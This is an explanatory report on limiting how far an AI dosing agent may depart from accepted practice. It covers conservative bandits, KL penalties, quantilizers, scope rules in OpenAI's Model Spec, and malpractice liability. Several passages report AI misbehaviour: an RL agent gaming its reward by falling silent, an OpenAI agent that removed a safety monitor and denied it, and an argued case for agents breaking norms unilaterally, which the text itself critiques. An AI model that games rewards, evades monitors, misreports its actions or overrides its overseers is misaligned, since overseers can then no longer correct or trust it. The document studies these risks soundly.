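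Researchers measure the price of this caution by regret, the difference between what a program earned and what the best action would have earned if chosen every time. For K alternatives over n rounds, Conservative UCB has regret of order

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

where L grows only with the logarithm of n. A program with no limit has regret of the order of the first term, so the limit adds a cost that barely grows with time. A simpler plan is to take the default until the budget is large enough for free exploration, but that multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 29 in the dosing case. Wu and colleagues also proved that no program can avoid an extra cost of order K/(αμ₀) in the worst case, so theirs is close to the best possible.

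The limit has two gaps that matter in a hospital. First, an agent can save up its budget. After 1,900 patients on the standard dose, the budget is 66.5, enough to give 100 patients in a row a dose that fails every time. Second, the limit never tightens. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) notes that a program can satisfy it and still fall further behind the best policy forever. At 1,000 patients a year, the hospital would be accepting up to 35 extra failures every year. Conservative UCB does much better because it learns, but a program that never learned would also satisfy the limit.

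### Treatments that last for days

A bandit algorithm can always rebuild its budget by returning to the default, because its earlier choices don't change what the default earns. In medical treatment, earlier choices can change how well the default works. If Monday's dose damages the kidneys, the standard dose on Tuesday may work worse than it would have if the patient had been taking it from the start. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the conservative limit to such problems. The paper compares the agent's expected reward so far with what the baseline would have earned from the same starting point, so losses from a bad situation the agent has created count against it.

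They use expected reward because even the best policy can have a run of bad luck, so no program can guarantee actual results. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) sets its limit on actual reward, but it assumes a default that gives the same known reward every time, which is not true of any drug.

CUCRL2, an algorithm from Garcelon and colleagues, keeps a range of plausible models of how the system responds. Before it adopts a bolder policy, it calculates how that policy would do under the worst of them. If the result would break the limit, it runs the baseline instead. Over T steps its regret grows with √T, the same rate as without a limit. However, the number of steps for which it may have to run the baseline also grows with √T, whereas Conservative UCB's default rounds grow only logarithmically. In a simulated stock-control problem, CUCRL2 never broke the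 limit, while the unrestricted version often did early on.

The √T result assumes that the system can eventually get from any state to any other under any policy. That holds for a warehouse, which can always restock, but not for a patient, who can die. Garcelon and colleagues also give a version for episodes of fixed length. Each patient's stay could be one episode, with the next patient starting afresh. A death then counts as one very bad episode, which good results in other patients can offset.

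*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the limit to each episode. Expected reward must stay above a threshold every time, so an agent cannot use earlier gains to offset later losses. The algorithm mixes the baseline with a bolder policy. In the dosing case, it could give each patient a one-in-20 chance of the untried dose. The constraint still adds only a fixed amount of regret, however long the agent learns. If the allowed loss is 3.5 percentage points and the standard dose is 10 points below the best one, that amount is about four times the theoretical minimum, ignoring constants and logarithms.

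Even this limit protects a patient's prospects only before the random draw. The one patient in 20 who draws the untried dose may still get one that never works. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires each chosen action to be worth at least (1 − α) times the baseline's reward. No patient could then get a dose that works less than 66.5% of the time. That brings back the original trap, unless results from similar doses reveal enough about the new one.

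### Delays, comparisons and separate limits on harm

A hospital might prefer to cap the total loss at a fixed number, such as 20 extra failures ever. Tor Lattimore proved that such a cap has a severe drawback for bandits whose rewards can change in any way. To keep its loss relative to one fixed action under the cap, a program must choose that action almost every time, so it may never detect that another has become better. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes how to avoid this by using a baseline that sometimes tries every action. The hospital's doctors meet this condition for the higher dose, which they give to 4% of patients, but not for the split dose.

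Hu and colleagues mainly address delayed results. While results are pending, a program can keep repeating a harmful action and build up what they call a "hidden debt". Their program requires more evidence to depart from the baseline when more results are missing, and its loss relative to the baseline then grows no faster than the logarithm of the total delay. The fictional hospital waits a month for each result and treats about 83 patients in that time. If it counted every departure with a pending result as a failure, about four of those 83 could get the split dose.

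Sometimes an agent learns only which of two options a person prefers, as when a doctor picks the better of two draft letters. Falling back on the default then teaches the agent nothing, because the person would be choosing between two identical options. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) instead pairs the default with whichever promising alternative the agent would learn most from. The paper's limit counts only the better option in each pair, so any pair that includes the default meets the limit. The added regret does not grow with time. The method suits choices where the person can discard the worse option, as with draft letters but not with doses given to a patient.

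All these limits apply to a single score, so a program can offset harm with success elsewhere. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a separate limit on expected harm in every episode. Their program draws many plausible models of how the world responds and uses a policy only if it stays within the limit in all of them. They tested it in simulation and on a real robot. They also state that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some prior knowledge. For the split dose, that knowledge might be how quickly the body clears the drug.

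### Penalties for distance

Developers of language models limit departures in another way. A model first learns to predict human text, which gives it a base policy β. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy π to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from β. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × ln[π(a) / β(a)]

where the sum covers every action and the unit is the nat. If the doctors' 4% is the baseline, a policy of giving everyone the higher dose is ln(1/0.04) = 3.2 nats away.

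A finite KL divergence does guarantee that an action with zero probability under the baseline keeps zero probability. It does much less to control actions that are merely rare. Suppose the baseline takes some action once in a million times and the agent takes it half the time. The divergence is then

½ × ln(0.5 / 0.000001) + ½ × ln(0.5 / 0.999999) ≈ 6.2

A budget of 6.2 nats is therefore enough to make a one-in-a-million action happen half the time, and even 1 nat can make it happen almost one time in ten. Because the measure is an average of logarithms, a millionfold increase in probability counts only six times as much as a tenfold one. The measure also captures how unusual an action is, not how harmful it is. A budget of 3.2 nats, just enough to give everyone the higher dose, would also let the agent order a one-in-a-million lethal overdose for more than a quarter of patients.

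These budgets apply to a single decision. For a sequence of decisions, the total matters, and averaging it over the sequence can make it look misleadingly small. For example, a total of 6.2 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time) averages about 0.006 nats per token.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how much more likely an agent can make any single action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. Her agent, called a quantilizer, ranks the actions in a baseline distribution by how good they look, keeps the best fraction q, and picks at random from those according to their baseline probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the baseline. If q is 0.1, an action with a one-in-a-million chance in the baseline has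 at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of being picked.

The limit on expected harm follows directly. If c(a) is the harm from action a, which can't be negative, then

expected harm = Σ over kept actions of [β(a) / q] × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the baseline

The bound holds even if nobody has told the agent what c is. Taylor also showed that no strategy with the same guarantee does better by the agent's own measure of success.

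A quantilizer limits rare actions more tightly than a KL budget that allows the same distance from the baseline. With q at 0.002, a quantilizer is about 6.2 nats from its baseline and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 2,000. A KL budget of 6.2 nats would allow that action half the time.

In the dosing case, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 would keep the 4% of choices that are higher doses and fill the other 6% with standard ones. It would then give the higher dose to 40% of patients, however strong the evidence became. With q at 0.04, every patient would get the higher dose. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, lists how to choose the acceptable risk as an unsolved question. It also describes the method's main appeal as letting designers trust a class of actions without trusting any single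 action in it.

That trust depends on which mistakes people make. If doctors make a harmful mistake 5% of the time and it happens to score highly on the agent's measure, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will make it half the time. The post *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption that designers may leave some failures out of a score but should not leave out the mistakes they themselves often make. That is reasonable for mistakes people recognize, but surgeons commonly performed the unnecessary radical mastectomies described earlier because they thought them good practice.

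MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when decisions repeat. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions in a row, each time picking from the better half of what a doctor might do. A doctor would pick from that half in any one decision half the time, but in all 20 only about once in a million cases, while the agent would do so every time. A limit on the whole sequence avoids this, though it is harder to calculate.

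Retraining can cause the same drift. Choi and colleagues prove that when each new policy is kept close to the last one, two steps can reach policies that no single step from the original policy could reach. If each update may make an action ten times as likely, six updates can turn a one-in-a-million action into a certainty. As with repeated non-inferiority trials, developers should compare each version with the original practice as well as with the previous version.

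### When the baseline is an imitation

A KL penalty can keep an agent close to its baseline, but a language model's baseline is a program that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty can then fail in unfamiliar situations. Suppose doctors would never order a tenfold dose, but their imitator, trained on limited records, assigns that order a probability of one in a million. If an agent orders it half the time, its KL divergence is 6.2 nats from the imitator but infinite from the doctors.

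Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of how people behave and gives shorter explanations more weight. Suppose the hospital has never had a power failure. Each explanation of the doctors' behavior has a rival that makes the same predictions until the power fails, then predicts that the doctors will do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the records equally well because the records contain no power failure. The rival is slightly longer, since it has to specify the event and the goal. If it takes ten more bits to write down, it gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. Once the power fails, an agent can act as the rival predicts for a one-off penalty of about 7 nats, then continue indefinitely with almost no further penalty.

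Collecting more records helps very little. More records cover more of the simple events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They then looked for the same weakness in a real model. An agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. The agent earned more reward when another program scored the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. The researchers chose a firm budget because a fixed penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty,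 and a penalty large enough to prevent that stopped the agent from learning anything.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and silence counted as neutral, which earned a steady half of the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of it. GPT-3.5, another language model, compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often.

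A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations the model learned from contained a teacher who kept answering a student with silence. If so, the agent was further from people than from the model that imitates them, as the argument predicts. The experiment does not confirm the whole theorem. Silence is a simple behavior, but the theorem concerns behavior that is simple because it maximizes reward. The theorem also assumes an ideal imitator far better than any that exists.

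Later work supports the concern about hard optimization more than the specific argument about unfamiliar events. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with a KL penalty of strength λ, the largest possible gain in reward is λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the old and new policies. At a given penalty, a larger gain therefore always means a larger distance between the policies. If the reward only approximates what people want, the results fall further from the ideal as the reward's errors grow and the penalty weakens. Combining several reward models helps, but it doesn't correct errors that the models share.

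*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) examines best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. This can make any answer at most N times as likely, much like a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Best-of-N sampling still goes wrong when the reward model is accurate only for typical answers, because the highest score may go to an atypical one. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of atypical answers.

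### Asking a person instead of acting

Cohen and colleagues recommend an imitator, from earlier work by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, that can ask a person for help instead of guessing. It keeps every explanation of people's behavior that remains plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the difference is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

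| | Standard dose | Higher dose | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First plausible explanation | 90% | 10% | – |
| Second plausible explanation | 60% | 40% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. In theory, the true explanation is very likely to remain among them as long as the imitator discards explanations slowly enough. An agent within 6.2 nats of this imitator is then also within 6.2 nats of the people, and it can never do something people would never do. As with any KL budget, it can still make a rare human mistake far more common.

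Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that asking becomes rare. If the agent asks with probability p₁ at the first decision, p₂ at the second and so on, the sum

p₁³ + p₂³ + p₃³ + …

is finite. The agent can therefore ask with a probability above 10%, or above any other fixed level, only a limited number of times. The total number of questions can still grow without end. For example, the theorem permits an agent whose chance of asking is 6% at the thousandth decision and 0.4% at the millionth. That agent would ask about 6,600 questions in its first million decisions. A finite sum can also be very large, so the result doesn't tell a hospital how many doctors it needs on call.

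The agent's questions, though rare, also tend to come at bad times. It asks when plausible explanations disagree, which is most likely in a situation nobody has seen before, such as the power failure, when doctors have the least time to answer. The exact method is also impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no leading model trained this way. A group of models could approximate the set of plausible explanations, but it would offer little protection if every model left out the same possibility. Products instead use written rules about when to ask, which are cruder but easier to check.

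### Which limit stops which harm

Suppose doctors mistakenly order a tenfold overdose once in a million times, and the overdose is always fatal. The limits differ enormously in how often they would allow an agent to order it.

| Limit on the agent | Most patients in 10,000 who could get the overdose, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Running total of successes within 5% of the standard dose's | 500 |
| Each patient's expected result within 5%, before a random draw | 500 |
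| Each dose reliably shown to work at least 66.5% of the time | 0 |
| KL budget of 1 nat per patient | 950 |
| KL budget of 6.2 nats per patient | 5,000 |
| Quantilizer with q at 0.1 | 0.1 |

A conservative bandit would soon learn to avoid the overdose, but its limit alone would not prevent the first deaths. The limit was designed for losses that a company can recover from, and it works well for those. The limits in the top three rows also depend on the hospital scoring a death as a failure. If "success" means that the patient does not return to the hospital within a month, patients who die count as successes, and those limits no longer protect anyone from a dose with enough such records. The KL and quantilizer figures stay the same however badly the hospital defines success, so those limits are more useful when nobody fully trusts the score.

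A hospital could combine these two limits by letting the agent choose only from doses that doctors give reasonably often, which rules out the overdose, and holding the running total within 5% while the agent learns which of those doses works best.

The agent still could not choose the split dose, since no doctor gives it. If the agent asks, a doctor can judge whether the idea is safe enough to try on a few patients. Once patients who received it are in the records, the split dose's probability under the baseline is no longer zero.

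## Setting what a deployed agent may do without asking

When the agent asks whether it may try the split dose, someone at the hospital must have the authority to approve it. Even excellent evidence about how likely the dose is to help doesn't settle who may decide to give it.

An agent has authority to do something if a person or organization entitled to decide the matter has allowed it, explicitly or by assigning a task that plainly includes it. Suppose the hospital lets its agent order doses of the drug for adults in this group, up to and including the higher dose, and requires a doctor to order anything else. The agent may then order the higher dose even if that departs from accepted practice. It would exceed its authority if it ordered a different drug, even one that any doctor would order.

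| | Within the agent's authority | Outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted practice | The standard dose | A routine scan that any doctor would order |
| Departure | The higher dose | Twice the higher dose |

An act can be customary without being authorized. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, a 2023 conference paper by Singh and Singh, mentions a real case, Tesla's "assertive" driving mode, which let a car roll slowly through a stop sign. Many human drivers do the same, but traffic law generally requires a complete stop. Tesla disabled the feature in 2022 after the US road-safety regulator objected.

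Courts have long treated skill and permission as separate questions. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a surgeon had a woman's consent to operate on her right ear. Once she was under anesthesia, he found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on it instead. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that this was a battery if she had not consented to it, however skillful the surgery.

Other people also plan around an agent's limits. A doctor might prescribe a second drug that strains the kidneys because she knows the agent can't exceed a certain dose of the first. If the agent exceeds it, the new dose may be safe for the first drug alone but harmful in combination with the second. And when an agent decides it needn't ask, it relies on the same judgment that would be at fault if the dose were a mistake. If ten of every hundred proposals would do harm and a doctor catches seven of those, asking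 cuts the number of harmful proposals carried out from ten to three. The agent should supply its evidence when it asks, since good evidence gives the doctor a reason to approve.

### OpenAI's rules on scope

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains the most detailed public rules of this kind. The company added two rules for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It compared the main one to the scope of work that a consultant agrees with a client.

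The scope rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) requires the user and the agent to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access along the way, and when it must stop and check. Sometimes the product sets the scope, as when a programmer turns on a setting that lets a coding tool change files directly. Otherwise the agent proposes one. In one example, a user tells the agent to go ahead and book everything for a business trip to London. The agent first suggests a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether that is right.

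The agent must then keep to the scope it agreed to, and "no exceptions apply", even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest. If it can't finish the task within that scope, or if a wider scope would give substantially better results, it has to tell the user and ask for approval. For example, an agent with a promising idea about dosing would have to ask permission before acting on it.

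Every scope must also have a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The same limits apply to any sub-agents it uses. The agent needs explicit authorization for certain risky activities, including deception and acquiring resources. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a standard form, with fields for permitted tools, time limit, maximum cost and any other constraints, so software can check it.

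To limit side effects within its scope, an agent should prefer actions it can easily reverse, and should use precautions such as a backup or a trial run before taking any it can't. If asked to delete old promotional emails, for instance, it might offer to archive them instead.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, contains the fullest comparison of the two versions. The revision moved the side-effects rule from the "Root" level, where nothing in a conversation can override it, to the "User" level, where a user can set it aside with an explicit instruction. An agent still needs explicit, specific permission before it imposes a much larger burden on the user than the request implies, or harms other people beyond what social norms allow.

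Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the demotion but reports that, according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, it made no functional difference, given what users could already permit. He finds the ranking of instructions otherwise fundamentally unchanged. The new level matters for a hospital because the "user" may be a tired doctor on a night shift. A hospital that builds its own agent on OpenAI's model counts as a developer, and a developer's instructions outrank a user's. The hospital should therefore put its dose limits in the developer instructions, where the doctor can't waive them.

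The revision also adds a Root-level duty to support human oversight. The model must cooperate when authorized people pause, correct or shut it down, and must accept that its judgment can be wrong even when it is confident. It should express any disagreement through proper channels. Mowshowitz notes that the revision also adds a rule against getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

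He also quotes a passage on how far a model may act on what it thinks someone really wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user will decide as if the user had already decided it. The earlier safeguard for an agent's forecasts of expert opinion follows the same principle.

### When nobody answers in time

A strict rule can do harm when an agent urgently needs permission and can't reach anyone. Suppose that 20 of the hospital's 1,000 patients a year need an urgent dose outside the agent's limits, and a doctor answers in time for 19 of them. Under the strict rule, one patient a year doesn't get the dose they urgently need.

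Letting the agent act whenever it judges that there is an emergency also lets it act when it is mistaken. If it wrongly sees an emergency in 1% of the other 980 patients, about ten people a year get a powerful dose they don't need. A narrower rule would make the agent call first and act only if nobody replies.

| Rule | Patients a year who go without an urgent dose | Patients a year who get one needlessly |
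| --- | --- | --- |
| Never act outside the limits without approval | 1 | 0 |
| Act whenever it judges there is an emergency | 0 | About 10 |
| Call first, and act only if nobody answers | 0 | About 0.5 |

These figures assume that the agent recognizes every real emergency and that doctors who answer always decide correctly, but they still show that the phone call prevents most of the harm. Whether to allow the narrow exception depends on what the dose does to someone who doesn't need it. The hospital must also specify how long the agent waits and how many people it tries to reach. Otherwise, one doctor missing one message could count as "nobody answered."

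For emergencies that people can foresee, standing orders are a better solution than letting an agent make its own exceptions. Hospitals already use them to let nurses give a named treatment in stated circumstances without calling a doctor. For example, a nurse may give glucose to a patient whose blood sugar has fallen dangerously low. An agent working under the same kind of order could respond quickly and stay within its scope, because a doctor would have approved the treatment beforehand.

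Standing orders can't cover an emergency that nobody imagined, so a patient will sometimes die because the agent followed the strict rule. Human doctors have more freedom. In *Mohr*, the court accepted that a doctor may treat consent as implied and do what is reasonably necessary to save an unconscious patient. A hospital could give the same freedom to an agent with a long record of correctly recognizing emergencies. Without such a record, the hospital would be relying on the agent's judgment in cases where nobody has tested it.

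Stopping can be dangerous too. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, a model defaults to inaction if two Root-level rules conflict, which is sensible for an agent that sends emails. But if an agent controls a drug pump, the hospital should decide in advance what the pump does when the agent's shutdown timer runs out. It might continue at the last rate a doctor approved and sound an alarm.

OpenAI warns that an agent that asks too often can teach people to confirm everything automatically. In the insulin trial described earlier, physicians adopted nearly all of the AI's recommendations. They may have done so because the advice was excellent or because they had stopped reading it closely. A hospital could find out by occasionally showing its physicians a deliberately wrong recommendation that the software prevents anyone from carrying out.

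### The case for breaking rules

Singh and Singh think a responsible agent should sometimes break a norm without waiting for permission. They define a norm as a law or any other requirement on social behavior. They argue that people trust someone who breaks a norm for a good reason more than someone who follows it blindly, and they list five kinds of reason: one's own interests, a client's interests, personal values, the public interest, and protest against the norm itself.

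A reason from this list is not enough by itself to justify a departure. To judge whether it does, they adapt three tests from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who speaks in public implicitly claims to be right in several ways and can be asked to defend each claim. Suppose a self-driving car crosses into the oncoming lane and its makers explain that it was avoiding a collision.

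- The objective test asks about the facts. Was a collision really about to happen?
- The subjective test asks about beliefs and intentions. Did the car's software actually predict a collision, even if it was mistaken?
- The practical test asks whether the action was justified in its context. If traffic was heavy, the car may have risked several head-on crashes to avoid a scraped bumper.

Singh and Singh take their evidence from court cases, because disputes that reach court tend to be hard and lawyers argue both sides for days. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock, and the dock owner's employee untied it. The storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill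 a young woman, and later killed her. The therapist had warned the campus police but not the woman or her parents. The California Supreme Court held that the duty to keep a patient's secrets gives way when someone else is in serious danger.

They also limit when a person has to break a norm. The person has no obligation to break it if nobody could foresee that following it would do harm, or if the connection between following it and the harm is too remote.

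In their mortgage example, whether a false income figure passes the three tests depends on the reason for it. A volunteer helps poor borrowers fill in loan applications and must report their incomes truthfully. Overstating a client's income to get them a bigger house fails the tests, because a loan they can't afford does them no good. Singh and Singh suggest that the same false figure could pass all three if the volunteer was correcting for a bank's bias against minorities.

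That conclusion is hard to accept when applied to an AI agent. If an agent handles 50,000 applications and falsifies some to offset a bias it believes it has found, every figure it reports becomes unreliable, including the ones that might prove the bias. It could instead report the pattern to a regulator's complaints office, or ask the people it works for to do so.

The cases also support independent action less than they seem to. Ploof had minutes to save his family and nobody to ask. In *Re A* (2001), which Singh and Singh cite as a justified departure from the parents' wishes, surgeons proposed to separate conjoined twins although the weaker one would certainly die, but the hospital sought a court ruling before anyone operated. Singh and Singh found no clear case that excused a professional for acting merely on a belief about the client's interest. They infer that society expects professionals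 to judge that interest correctly, so one who breaks a norm and also fails the client can be faulted for both.

In the dosing case, the objective test is whether the 32 successes in 40 came from the dose rather than the choice of patients. The subjective test is whether the agent chose the dose because of those results, which its written explanation may not reveal. The practical test is the hardest to pass. A doctor can look at the records before a decision has to be made, so acting without asking would be unreasonable even if the agent were right about the dose. The three tests are more useful to the hospital when it writes the agent's standing orders and when it later reviews what the agent did.

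### Refusing an order

Guide dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands. If the owner says "forward" when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone, 2021) lists it among the skills a robot guide would need.

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz gave a robot a simple set of checks to run before it obeys an order. It checks whether it knows how to do the task, is able to do it, and should do it now. It also checks whether the speaker has the standing to give the order and whether obeying would break a norm. When someone tells it to walk off the edge of a table, it refuses and explains that this is unsafe, but it obeys if the person promises to catch it.

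Refusing an order is different from exceeding authority. An agent that declines to give a tenfold overdose has not given itself the power to choose another treatment. A wrong refusal can still harm a patient who needed the drug. Suppose one order in 10,000 is a dangerous mistake, and the agent stops nearly all of these but also one correct order in 1,000. It will then stop about ten correct orders for each real mistake. If a refusal is final, those ten patients miss a dose. If the agent only holds the order until a doctor has reviewed it, they each wait a few minutes. For an order that would probably kill the patient, the hospital could require two people to agree before overriding the agent.

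*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, mathematically compares a robot that obeys every order with one that works out what people want. When people give imperfect orders, the second robot can do better. But its advantage can disappear if it has misunderstood what people care about, for example by leaving out something that matters to them. The researchers conclude that robots should sometimes disobey but lean toward obedience.

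An order to stop needs a separate rule. Under the October 2026 Model Spec, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, a model that disagrees with an authorized decision to shut it down may object but must comply. An agent that is wrong about dosing would probably also think that shutting it down is a mistake, so the hospital learns very little from its objection about which of them is right.

### Approval in advance

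Regulators have begun to approve some changes before anyone makes them. A company that significantly alters a medical device in the United States normally needs a new FDA review. In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software two years later. A company with an approved plan can make the changes in the plan without another application.

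In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make and sets out a protocol for each one, covering the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass and how users will receive it. The company also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together. The device has to stay within its intended use, and a change outside the plan generally needs its own review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

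If the FDA regulated the hospital's agent as a device, a plan might let its developer retrain the part that estimates kidney function, provided the new version was at least as accurate as the original on 500 patients whose data had not been used to train it. A plan for "any dosing improvement the agent discovers" would be much harder to write, because nobody could say in advance what to test. Even with an approved plan, the hospital would still decide whether to use the new version, and for which patients.

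Utah's program for Doctronic's prescription-renewal AI widens the agent's authority in stages. When the program began in January 2026, Politico reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI handled that class alone, and that the AI would pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

If doctors find no serious error in 250 renewals, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.2%. That would still allow as many as 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals, so someone needs to keep checking a sample. The reviews also show only that the AI renews prescriptions when a doctor would, not that it could safely change or start one. So it makes sense that the state's newer path for first acne prescriptions begins again with full review.

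### A permission record

A hospital can combine these ideas in a short form that people complete before an agent departs from accepted practice. The form below covers the trial of the higher dose, where the agent has less freedom than in the earlier example because it may give that dose only when the trial assigns it.

| Entry | The dosing case |
| --- | --- |
| Default | The standard dose, which succeeds in 70% of cases. The agent also gives it if the permission lapses or nobody answers. |
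| Proposed departure | The higher dose, for eligible adults whom the trial assigns to it at random and who have agreed to take part. |
| Evidence | 32 successes in 40 past patients. Someone has read the 40 charts, but doctors may still have chosen stronger patients. |
| Can it be undone? | Partly. A doctor can lower later doses, but kidney damage may be permanent. |
| Approved by | The research review board and a named senior physician, neither with a financial interest in the agent. |
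| Limit | 290 patients on the higher dose, with no more than 45 awaiting results at once. Nobody with failing kidneys. |
| Stopping condition | Pause at the first kidney failure. Check the results when each group has 145 patients. Permission ends after nine months. |
| Log | The patient's data, the random assignment, the dose, the agent's version, any human decision and the result after a month. |

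The pause for kidney failure is strict because the standard dose never causes it. If the higher dose damages the kidneys of 2% of patients, there is a 95% chance of at least one case among the first 145 people who take it. Some patients' kidneys fail for other reasons, so a pause should lead to a review and need not end the trial. The permission applies to one version of the agent. An update requires a new form unless the people who approved the current form also approved that kind of change.

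Filling in a form doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey it. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the October revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Anthropic reported the same month that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use.

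The hospital should therefore build the limits into systems that the agent can't change. The pharmacy's software could reject any order for the higher dose that lacks a valid trial number, and refuse the 291st order whatever reason the agent gives. Neither the agent nor its developer should be able to edit the log. The log should also include requests that people turned down or never answered, so that the hospital can follow those patients and learn what harm its limits do them.

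## Judging a departure after harm has occurred

Some departures will do harm even if the hospital's software enforces every limit on its agent. Suppose a patient's kidneys fail after the agent gives the higher dose, and the patient sues. A judge or jury that already knows the outcome must then decide whether the people responsible for the agent acted reasonably.

### Why standard care looked like the safe choice

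In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out how American malpractice law would probably treat a doctor who gets advice from an AI. Their paper, *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, covers eight cases, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

| The AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
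| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard care, right | Good result, no liability | Harm, liability |
| Standard care, wrong | Harm, no liability | Good result, no liability |
| Nonstandard care, right | Good result, no liability | Harm, no liability |
| Nonstandard care, wrong | Harm, liability | Good result, no liability |

The doctor is liable only for mistakenly departing from standard practice, either by rejecting good standard advice or by following bad nonstandard advice. Mistakenly adhering to standard practice also harms the patient in two cases, but the doctor isn't liable in either. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that doctors were legally safest using AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway.

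Suppose the higher dose really works 80% of the time and the standard dose 70%. If a doctor gives 1,000 patients the higher dose, 200 will do badly, and each can complain that the doctor departed from standard practice. With the standard dose, 300 will do badly, but none can make that complaint. The doctor who helps 100 more patients therefore takes on more legal risk. Tacconelli (2023), in *AI and Increased Medical Liability?*, describes the resulting worry that malpractice law could deprive doctors and patients of useful tools.

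The table is based on a single standard of care. But under a rule like *Bolam*, a doctor who follows the AI's unusual advice is not liable if a responsible group of doctors would have done the same.

### How lay people assign blame

Jurors decide many American malpractice cases, so a doctor's legal risk depends partly on what lay people consider reasonable. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) tested these judgments on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each person read one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care and a doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In every scenario, the doctor's decision harmed the patient, and participants judged the doctor's liability.

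When the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice reduced the doctor's risk of liability, as Price, Gerke and Cohen had predicted. Participants gave no similar protection to a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice and gave standard care, though Price, Gerke and Cohen had predicted that this doctor would also be safe.

One possible explanation is that people give a doctor credit both for following standard care and for following the AI. If the AI recommends standard care, a doctor who accepts the advice gets both kinds of credit, and one who rejects it gets neither. If the AI recommends something unusual, the doctor gets one kind of credit either way, so accepting and rejecting the advice earn about the same amount.

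Tobia and colleagues concluded that malpractice law is unlikely to undermine medical AI and may even encourage its use. The second claim has less support than the first, because every doctor in their experiment had an AI, so the results can't show whether a doctor would be safer from liability without one.

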